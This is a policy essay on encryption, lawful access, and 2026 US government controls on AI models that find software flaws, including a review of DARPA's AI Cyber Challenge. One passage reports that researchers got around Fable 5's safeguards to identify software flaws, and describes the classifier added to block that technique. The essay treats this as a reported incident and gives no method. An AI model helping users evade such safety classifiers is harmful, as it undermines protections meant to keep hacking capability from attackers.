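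Seized phones in an evidence room do not install updates, so police may learn from each patch Apple publishes how to open phones they already hold. A burst of AI repairs could therefore help them for a while. Some flaws are also in a chip's permanent memory, which updates cannot change. However, many unlocking tools work only if the owner has entered the passcode since the phone last started, and iPhones now restart themselves after three days without being unlocked, which locks most of the data again. AI repairs would most hinder police who secretly monitor a phone the suspect still uses, because they need a flaw that works on the latest software.

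Investigators also have other sources of evidence. Phone companies have records of who called whom and roughly where they were. Cloud providers can often hand over backups, and the FBI had the San Bernardino phone's backups up to October 2015, about six weeks before the attack. Informants can show police the messages they receive. From 2018 to 2021 the FBI secretly ran Anom, an encrypted phone service for criminals. Because it ran the service, the FBI could read customers' messages without exploiting a software flaw, and the operation led to more than 800 arrests.

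These substitutes work best against groups, where any member can talk or choose an insecure phone. They are much less useful for recovering photographs that exist only on one device, or for investigating an attacker who told nobody.

The last step in Green's argument, from a scarcity of vulnerabilities to a legal mandate for access, has the weakest support. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI did drop its demand once it had an exploit. But after a shooting at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the FBI opened the gunman's iPhones without Apple's help, and the attorney general still called for a law. Britain gives its police and spies broad legal powers to hack and has also ordered Apple to maintain access. The British orders and the main European plans date from 2025, before Mythos Preview, so the flaws it found cannot have caused them.

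Green also opposes back doors and is predicting what police will want. It would be much better evidence if a police chief or minister asked for built-in access because AI had made exploits scarce. The British government publicly argues that encryption protects terrorists and child abusers, and that argument would be the same if exploits were plentiful. Scarcity would probably strengthen the existing demand for access by removing its opponents' best answer, which is that police can hack the phone instead.

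### How many investigations encryption blocks

Investigators have a serious argument for access to locked phones. In 2015 someone shot and killed Brittney Mills at her front door in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, when she was eight months pregnant. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but police could not unlock the phone. She would presumably have wanted them to read the diary, and no informant could replace what she had written.

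Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who compared access to encrypted data with a judge's power to authorise a search of a home, a parcel or a car. On this view, a company should not be able to design a product that puts evidence beyond the reach of every court.

It is hard to say how often police are unable to open a device. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 it admitted that the figure was wrong because it had combined three databases and counted many phones more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. On that estimate, the FBI had overstated the number by a factor of roughly four to eight while asking for a change in the law.

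Even a correct count of locked phones would be a poor measure of failed cases. Some of the phones hold nothing useful, and police may get the same evidence elsewhere. The count could also understate the problem, because officers who know that a model is impossible to open may never send it to the laboratory. A useful count would require following each case to its end and recording whether the missing data mattered.

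Agence Europe's *Lawful access to data by law enforcement authorities* reports that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. This shows both how much police need digital data and how much they already get. In a 2018 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, American police named identifying which company held the data as their main difficulty more often than opening a locked device. Better training and faster replies from companies would solve some of that problem without changing encryption.

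### Britain's orders to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to most of what its customers store in iCloud, so it can comply with a warrant. Its optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to maintain access.

The order is a technical capability notice under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). A notice makes a company keep the ability to hand over data, but the authorities still need a warrant to get anyone's data. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to British customers in February 2025. People who had already turned it on still had it in September 2026, according to MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026), although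 Martin describes the withdrawal as complete.

The judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe what followed. Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The new order covers only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

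On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the main hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a parallel claim that the organization brought with Liberty and two others.

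The secrecy has made it harder for other governments to object. Carmichael and colleagues cite a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

Apple seems to have complied by removing a protection, which takes less work than building a new way in. British customers who missed the deadline now depend on Apple to protect their keys from thieves and improper requests. An AI model that scanned Apple's code would find nothing to repair, because the software works as Apple intended.

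### Plans in Europe and North America

The European Commission published a plan for police access to data in June 2025. According to Wahl (2025), it promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. The plan did not announce a law that would require companies to break encryption, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*. If the Commission mainly funds tools for getting into devices, it will rely on the same flaws that AI is removing.

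The Commission wants solutions that give police access while protecting cybersecurity. A member of Europe's incident response community called this a roadmap for "a square that is also round", according to CERT.at (2025), Austria's national response team. CERT.at later judged that the expert report behind the plan was well argued, but strictly from the police's point of view.

A separate European dispute concerns scanning messages for images of child abuse. In July 2026 the EU extended until 2028 a temporary scheme that allows companies to scan messages, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the European Parliament had taken the position that the scheme should exclude end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and receiver can read. Canada's government has proposed a Lawful Access Act, Bill C-22. In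 *The EU must act now to protect privacy and encryption* (2026), Khan, Maheshwari and Kolaja urged European leaders to press for changes to the bill.

In the United States, a 2016 draft bill from Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein and a 2020 bill from Senator Lindsey Graham would both have required companies to decrypt data for a court, but neither became law. In December 2026, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency was trying to slow AI companies' work on encryption. This is a different kind of pressure, because limiting such research would not give police access to anyone's phone.

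A government without hackers would have at least as much reason to want lawful access, since it could not break into systems itself. These laws and proposals are therefore poor evidence that states are protecting their stock of exploits, but they can still leave software less secure.

### An opening that patches cannot remove

A patch can close an accidental flaw that police rely on. If the law required access, however, a company that found the opening would have to leave it in place, and a foreign spy who learned to use it could expect it to be there for years.

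The risk that someone will steal the keys to a mandated access system builds up over time. If the chance of theft were 2% a year, to take an invented number, the chance of at least one theft in 20 years would be 33%. A theft could expose every user at once, whereas police who lose a single exploit usually lose a way into particular versions of particular products.

AI weakens one traditional objection to access mandates, that engineers cannot build such a complicated system without mistakes. A good model might have detected the weakness of Clipper's short check value before anyone made the chips, and a machine-checked proof could show that an access system opens only for the right key. But the proof would not show that the right people hold the key, and it could not stop an official from selling the key or a less democratic government from demanding the same access.

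The safest designs require police to physically have the phone. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed that each phone should store its passcode encrypted so that only its maker could read it. Police with a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the maker and receive the decrypted one. The phone would then never work normally again, so that nobody could use it to spy on the owner unnoticed. A thief would need both the phone and the maker's secret key, which rules out remote, large-scale spying like Salt Typhoon's. Green and other critics replied that the maker would have to use that key for thousands of police requests a year, which makes it far harder to protect than a key that stays in a vault.

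## Government control over who may use the strongest AI tools in 2026

Laws on built-in access apply to products that people already use, but in 2026 the US government also intervened at an earlier stage by limiting who could use the AI models that find and repair flaws. In April it objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. In June it imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from all customers for more than two weeks.

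Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly trying out the technology for hacking. So a government that hacks was restricting a tool that removes software flaws, as the hypothesis of state resistance predicts. But fear of criminals, a shortage of computing power or a political quarrel could also explain the restrictions.

### The dispute over expanding Glasswing

In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. Officials had security concerns and also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use.

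Both worries had some basis. Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission. The company was also sometimes short of capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Anthropic's chatbot had suffered outages and that the company sometimes limited use at peak hours. Anthropic denied that this was a reason to keep Glasswing small, and a spokesperson told Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "compute is not a constraint".

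The White House raised no such objection to OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.5 to any customer who wanted it and relied on the model's safeguards to prevent misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 might be even better than Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. In *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, Uren (2026) found it funny that the government had cracked down on the more cautious company.

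Uren also doubted that restricting the newest models would achieve much. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, had found some of the same bugs as Mythos by using software to coordinate older commercial and open-weight models. An expert with an older model can therefore do some of what a novice can do with a new one. But bugs are easier to find once someone has shown that they exist, so Provos's result does not prove that the older models would have found them first.

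The objection delayed the expansion but did not prevent it. By June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The programme was now larger than the one the White House had opposed. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* describes an expansion that included the EU's cybersecurity agency and participants from Japan, South Korea and India.

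### The NSA gets Mythos before CISA

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and President Trump told agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge blocked parts of these measures in March, and the government appealed.

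By April 19 the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite its parent department's stance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorised the agency to continue. In May the NSA and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract that would prevent the model from being used on Americans' data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the contract mentions no limit on using the model to hack foreign networks, which is part of the NSA's job.

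In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA had moved on to offensive uses of Mythos. Summaries of the story disagree about how far the agency had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* is more cautious. It reports that the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's systems for flaws, and had only begun to explore offensive uses.

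Later reporting fits the cautious version better. In August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is good evidence that the agency was preparing to hack with the model, but much weaker evidence that it had already done so.

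The tests on Microsoft's systems may matter more for ordinary users. Any new flaw the tests revealed would probably fall under the equities review. The reports do not show whether the agency told Microsoft what it found.

On June 11, officials were still discussing whether to let CISA, which protects civilian government networks, scan federal networks with Mythos (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). The first report that the NSA had the model had come more than seven weeks earlier.

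The government appears to have put hacking ahead of repair, but CISA was also in a weak position to compete. It had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The NSA also protects military and classified networks, so it had defensive reasons to want the model early.

### Section 3 of the June order

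Executive Order 14409, which also set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, gave the NSA a formal role in deciding which models need special handling. Section 3 describes a voluntary process. For a company with a new model, it works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The NSA's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
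3. The company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The company and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot read a licensing power into section 3, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

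The government gets access before outside defenders do, so the NSA could study a model for a month before a hospital or a software maker had it. A month is a long time for this kind of work. The scan that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000, so an agency could pay for 50 like it with $1 million. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, allows for rules on how the government uses the models but sets none, and it does not forbid agencies from searching for flaws to exploit.

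Other parts of the order and its drafting history suggest that the NSA's head start was not the administration's main concern. The order's stated purpose in choosing partners is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of review, which could have given the NSA a longer head start, but Trump rejected it because he thought it might stifle innovation.

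A reasonable argument for the NSA's role is that few people outside the agency know as much about what a skilled attacker could do with a given model. Early access for spy agencies also had support in both parties. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have it (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). But the arrangement lets an agency that benefits from unpatched flaws decide which flaw-finding tools need special handling, using a test that outsiders cannot see.

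The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department that already tested models for the government, could have provided a check on the NSA's classified judgements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By late June there were reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised them with the White House. If the reports were right, the public lost its best way of comparing the NSA's judgements with anyone else's.

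### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Then the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to identify software flaws. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the controls applied to every location outside the United States and to every foreign person inside it. Anthropic would need licences to supply the models to those places or people, and faced financial and civil penalties for not complying.

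Anthropic could have blocked whole countries, but it could not reliably tell whether a user in Chicago was Canadian. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the rule would also have covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everybody. Americans lost access entirely, whereas the old encryption rules had left many of them with a weaker version of a product.

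The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. Officials told Axios that they had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the government's request seriously enough, and that this had damaged trust. The government had reportedly told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

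Accounts also differ on how serious the problem was. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic tested this and concluded nearly the opposite. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, also found these flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

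Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could easily have repeated the comparison, and officials have not disputed it in their published remarks. If the result is right, the controls took almost nothing away from attackers. Kimi is Chinese, so an American export rule could not keep it from anyone abroad. However, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated and does not show what a more determined user might have got by the same method. Amazon told Fox Business that it does not share the details of such discussions.

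The shutdown also affected parts of the NSA. Some analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. Its red teams, which break into the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had been testing classified networks. They reportedly lost access to the model because they had used it through Glasswing.

On June 26 the government let about 100 American companies and federal agencies resume using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners and the remaining American ones had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when they could use it again. Washington therefore kept some influence over which foreign defenders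 got the stronger tool even after the formal controls ended.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

The government did not publish its conditions for lifting the controls. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially on foreigners' access. Anthropic has described a new filter and four commitments.

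The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that any request they missed would be unlikely to do much damage. It had made this safety margin wider than ever for Fable 5. The new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

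A small increase in false alarms can affect many people, because very few users are attackers. For example, if programmers sent a million harmless requests a day and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2% (both figures are invented), the filter would block another 10,000 of them a day. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can still help but may miss a flaw that Fable 5 would have caught. Large companies in Glasswing can avoid this by using Mythos 5, but volunteers who maintain open-source libraries on ordinary subscriptions don't have access to it.

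Anthropic's four commitments to the government were:

- To give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's own technical staff.
- To tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and take part in the new clearinghouse.
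- To set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- To work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing across the industry.

All four items on the list make sense for a government that wants to prevent misuse, but some would also help a government that wants to hack. With early access, an agency can learn what a model can do before its targets can use the same model to repair their systems. The list does not cover offensive use, and Anthropic identifies the agencies that will get access only as designated partners.

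Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the June bypass would score close to zero on the first measure. Anthropic is hardly neutral, since it wrote the draft after its own dispute, but officials in June had no agreed scale.

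### Approval spreads to OpenAI

OpenAI's main programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, bases access on who the user is. Everyone gets the standard model with its safeguards. People in security jobs can verify their identity to get looser safeguards, and proven defenders can get more specialised versions with fewer restrictions. This form of differential access does not need a government to approve each customer.

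In June, on the day some organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the preview was confined to the United States. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI had planned an open launch from the start, so the request delayed general access by about two weeks.

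OpenAI said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this had already happened, because companies could hardly treat the next request as optional after the government punished one of them for ignoring a request. The center is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, though it accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic's models.

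### The unpublished framework

In August the White House finished the detailed framework that section 3 required, but did not release it. Companies that attended a briefing could read it but not scan or photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. While the government reviews a model, the company's employees have limited access to it, and it stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

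The framework exempts open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Because users can remove these models' safeguards, the exemption leaves a large gap in a policy meant to keep hacking tools from enemies, and the gap is just as large if the aim is to keep repair tools from defenders.

"We want access to all the models", the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. A June national security directive had told intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. Kosiba did not say which companies were cooperating, or whether any had let the NSA use an unreleased model.

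The list of trusted partners is also secret. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs, which had been left out of the discussions, worried that the rules would entrench the biggest companies. Defenders face a similar problem, since a water company or a software maintainer cannot easily object to being left off a list that nobody outside the process has seen.

The rules were still vague when OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that people involved still did not know how companies should approach the government, who would review the models, or exactly which models the rules covered. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026,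 *AISN #83*). A new task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will carry out the accord and may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Allied governments do not know whether they will have access to the strongest American models. Britain's intelligence agencies said in April that they could use Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, but the June controls made no exception for allies. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not answer (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that in mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign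 governments. By late 2026, American policy on access rested on an unpublished document and whatever companies had privately agreed to.

### Five possible motives

Fear of misuse explains the timing of the June controls well. The government acted within three days of the release, after hearing about the bypass. It reopened Mythos 5 to selected organisations first and kept the public model offline until Anthropic had a new filter. Fear of misuse explains the scope of the controls less well. The rule restricted people by nationality, so it covered a security team at a Toronto hospital but not a criminal in Texas, and it didn't restrict weaker models that could produce the same results. Anthropic said as much on the day, but officials who already distrusted the company may not have believed it, and may have sincerely feared misuse even if they were mistaken.

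An administration official gave Axios a second reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. The order had given officials until July 2 to act on the defence of military and classified systems, and the controls ended two days earlier. The timing may be a coincidence, since nobody could have secured all those networks in 18 days and Lutnick's statement on June 30 credited the government's work with Anthropic on Fable 5. The shutdown had also taken Mythos 5 away from the red teams that were looking for holes in classified networks, though officials may not have expected Anthropic to cut off everyone.

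The government's wish for priority access fits the April dispute and section 3 better than it fits the June controls, which interrupted the government's own work. Spy agencies were badly short of the newest chips, and the White House had approved a $9 billion request to buy more. But the shortage was mostly in classified data centres, which are physically separate from commercial ones. Letting another 70 companies use Mythos through ordinary cloud services would not have taken chips from the classified centres. It could have slowed only any work the agencies did on Anthropic's ordinary systems.

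Several of the government's actions fit a motive of protecting American hacking. It singled out foreigners, and the NSA's targets are foreign. It also put the NSA in charge of designating models, gave the agency a head start, and kept a say over which foreign defenders got Mythos 5. But it let Glasswing expand to more than 15 countries, allowed Fable 5 back on sale worldwide, and exempted open-weight models, which any foreign ministry can download. Officials trying to keep foreign software weak would have had to be very careless to leave so many ways around their policy. The NSA's cut-off is weaker evidence against this motive than it first seems, because the agency may have kept the earlier Mythos for its hacking.

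The December report that the NSA was trying to slow AI companies' work on encryption is the best reason not to rule out this explanation. It suggests that the agency is willing to ask companies to hold back research. But AI that breaks encryption would threaten American secrets as well as foreign ones, so the request may not have been meant to protect the NSA's own access.

The government's dispute with Anthropic probably affected how harshly it treated the company. Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received only a request, and officials openly complained about Anthropic's attitude. Allies of the administration have denied that the Pentagon dispute played a part. The government could also have treated the companies differently because OpenAI agreed to what it asked and Anthropic, according to officials, did not. The dispute cannot explain why the government also delayed OpenAI's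 GPT-5.6.

On this evidence, fear of misuse is the most likely cause of the June export controls, and bad relations made them blunter than necessary. A government with no hackers could easily have imposed the same controls, but it would have had less reason to write section 3 this way, because a civilian office could have run the tests and chosen the partners. Section 3 is therefore better evidence of an intelligence interest than the export controls are. Still, it mostly shows that agencies want the tools for themselves first, which is different from wanting to keep them from others. Defenders who must wait for the NSA face the same delay in either case.

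### Records that would settle the question

Most of the evidence that could separate these motives probably exists, but the government or the companies hold it.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Decisions on foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 | Whether makers of software that the NSA is likely to target waited longer than foreign banks or hospitals |
| Logs from the 30-day reviews | Whether the users came from testing and defence teams or from hacking units |
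| Dates when the NSA found flaws with Mythos and told the makers | Whether it reported them promptly or kept them for use |
| Anthropic's capacity figures for April | Whether 70 more organisations would have slowed government work |
| The response to a similar bypass at another company | Whether officials treat a company they like in the same way |
| Advice from the NSA before the June 12 letter | Whether the agency asked for the controls, opposed them or heard about them afterwards |

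The last of these would be the most direct evidence. If the NSA argued for keeping the models from foreign defenders because its own access was at risk, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If it first heard of the controls when its analysts lost the use of Mythos 5, the controls are very unlikely to have been its idea. The review logs may be the easiest to obtain, since the framework already requires companies or agencies to keep them, and the congressional intelligence committees could ask to see them without making anything public.

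## Why states also pay for and promote hardened software

Long before the US government restricted Anthropic's models, it paid researchers through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build systems that do similar repair work, and it had them give the results away. DARPA belongs to the same department as the NSA, which has advised programmers to move away from the languages that make buffer overflows possible. A government determined to keep software weak would have had little reason to fund that work or give that advice.

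### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and a federal health research agency ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

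The organisers hid 63 flaws, most of them imitations of old ones, in copies of widely used programs. A team earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, and three to six for a patch that fixed it without breaking anything else. It could earn up to seven more points for correctly grouping its findings about one flaw, and lose as many for grouping them wrongly. Slow answers earned less, and a team with many wrong answers lost part of its total. The rules rewarded repair more than discovery and penalised false alarms, which waste maintainers' time.

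| Team | Points for triggering flaws | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

Final scores also include points for grouping findings and judging bug reports, minus penalties. The scores measure reliability at least as much as skill. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to system failures. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crippled Team Atlanta's two closest rivals. 42-b3yond-6ug was second best at triggering flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted answers.

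Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task understates the cost of finding each flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives it as the cost of each successful answer, and one flaw could produce several answers from several teams. Computing and models cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw found and $6,600 for each one patched, counting real flaws as well as those planted for the contest. This is still cheap, though it leaves out two years of salaries and the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

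*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports that the finalists had to publish their systems as open source. All seven are now available, so a foreign ministry can use them to repair software that the NSA might want to break into. If an agency had held a veto over defensive research, it would surely have objected to the open-source requirement.

Publication did not lead to wide use. More than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that hardly anyone outside the original teams could run the systems, because they depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had shut down. The winning system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, some of them from the university behind that system, adapted it to run on local computers and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity. Neglect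 explains the delay better than sabotage does, since DARPA had set aside another $1.4 million to get the technology into real infrastructure software.

Health officials had an obvious reason to pay for the AI Cyber Challenge. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) quotes the deputy health secretary's estimate that a 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital group Ascension cost up to $1.6 billion, nearly 190 times the top three prizes combined.

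### Safer languages and proofs

DARPA also pays for work that prevents flaws. Its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) began in 2024 and aims to automate the conversion of old C programs. This is harder than translating line by line because Rust code must make clear which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and C programmers often never wrote that down. A crude translator can get around the problem by marking most of the new code "unsafe", but this turns off some of the checks that justify switching to Rust. DARPA therefore wants the translated code to resemble what a skilled Rust programmer would write.

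Between 2012 and 2017, researchers in an earlier DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, rebuilt the software of a small drone and an unmanned Boeing helicopter, using components with machine-checked proofs of their security properties. Professional attackers who started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer spent six weeks trying to reach the rest and failed. A newer programme, PROVERS, is meant to make such proofs practical for engineers without special training. The armed forces have a direct interest in this work because an enemy could disable a helicopter by hacking it.

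The NSA's advice on programming languages is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the NSA is itself a hacking agency. In November 2022 it recommended moving from C and C++ to languages such as Rust, Go, Java and Swift where possible. It cited Microsoft and Google, which attributed about 70% of their vulnerabilities to memory errors. A year later the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies urged software makers to publish plans for the change, and CISA and the FBI later set January 1, 2026 as the target date for publishing them. The NSA and CISA repeated the advice in June 2025.

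EternalBlue, one of the NSA's best weapons, depended on this kind of error, so the agency was telling everyone to remove a type of flaw it had exploited itself. There is evidence for this recommendation from outside the agency, which matters because the NSA's role in Dual EC gave people good reason to be suspicious of its advice. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages.

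The NSA gave up little when it issued this advice, though, because the advice was voluntary, old C code will remain in use for decades, and skilled hackers can turn to logic bugs. The agency's support for a change that takes 20 years does not prove that it would welcome an AI system that made the same change in two years.

Other governments pay for hardening too. Britain put about £70 million into chips that use a design DARPA had helped fund and block many memory errors. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays people to maintain open-source components that much of the economy relies on, and the repairs are free to everyone, including countries that German intelligence watches.

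### What the June order delivered for defence

Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA its role in reviewing new models, also ordered agencies to protect the government's own computers. In the Federal Register text, section 2(a) required the Committee on National Security Systems to prioritise the defence of classified and military systems, and section 2(b) required the defence secretary to do the same for the department's networks. Section 2(c) required CISA to issue binding directives for civilian agencies, expand programmes that provide AI-enabled defensive tools, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get such tools. Each task was due within 30 days.

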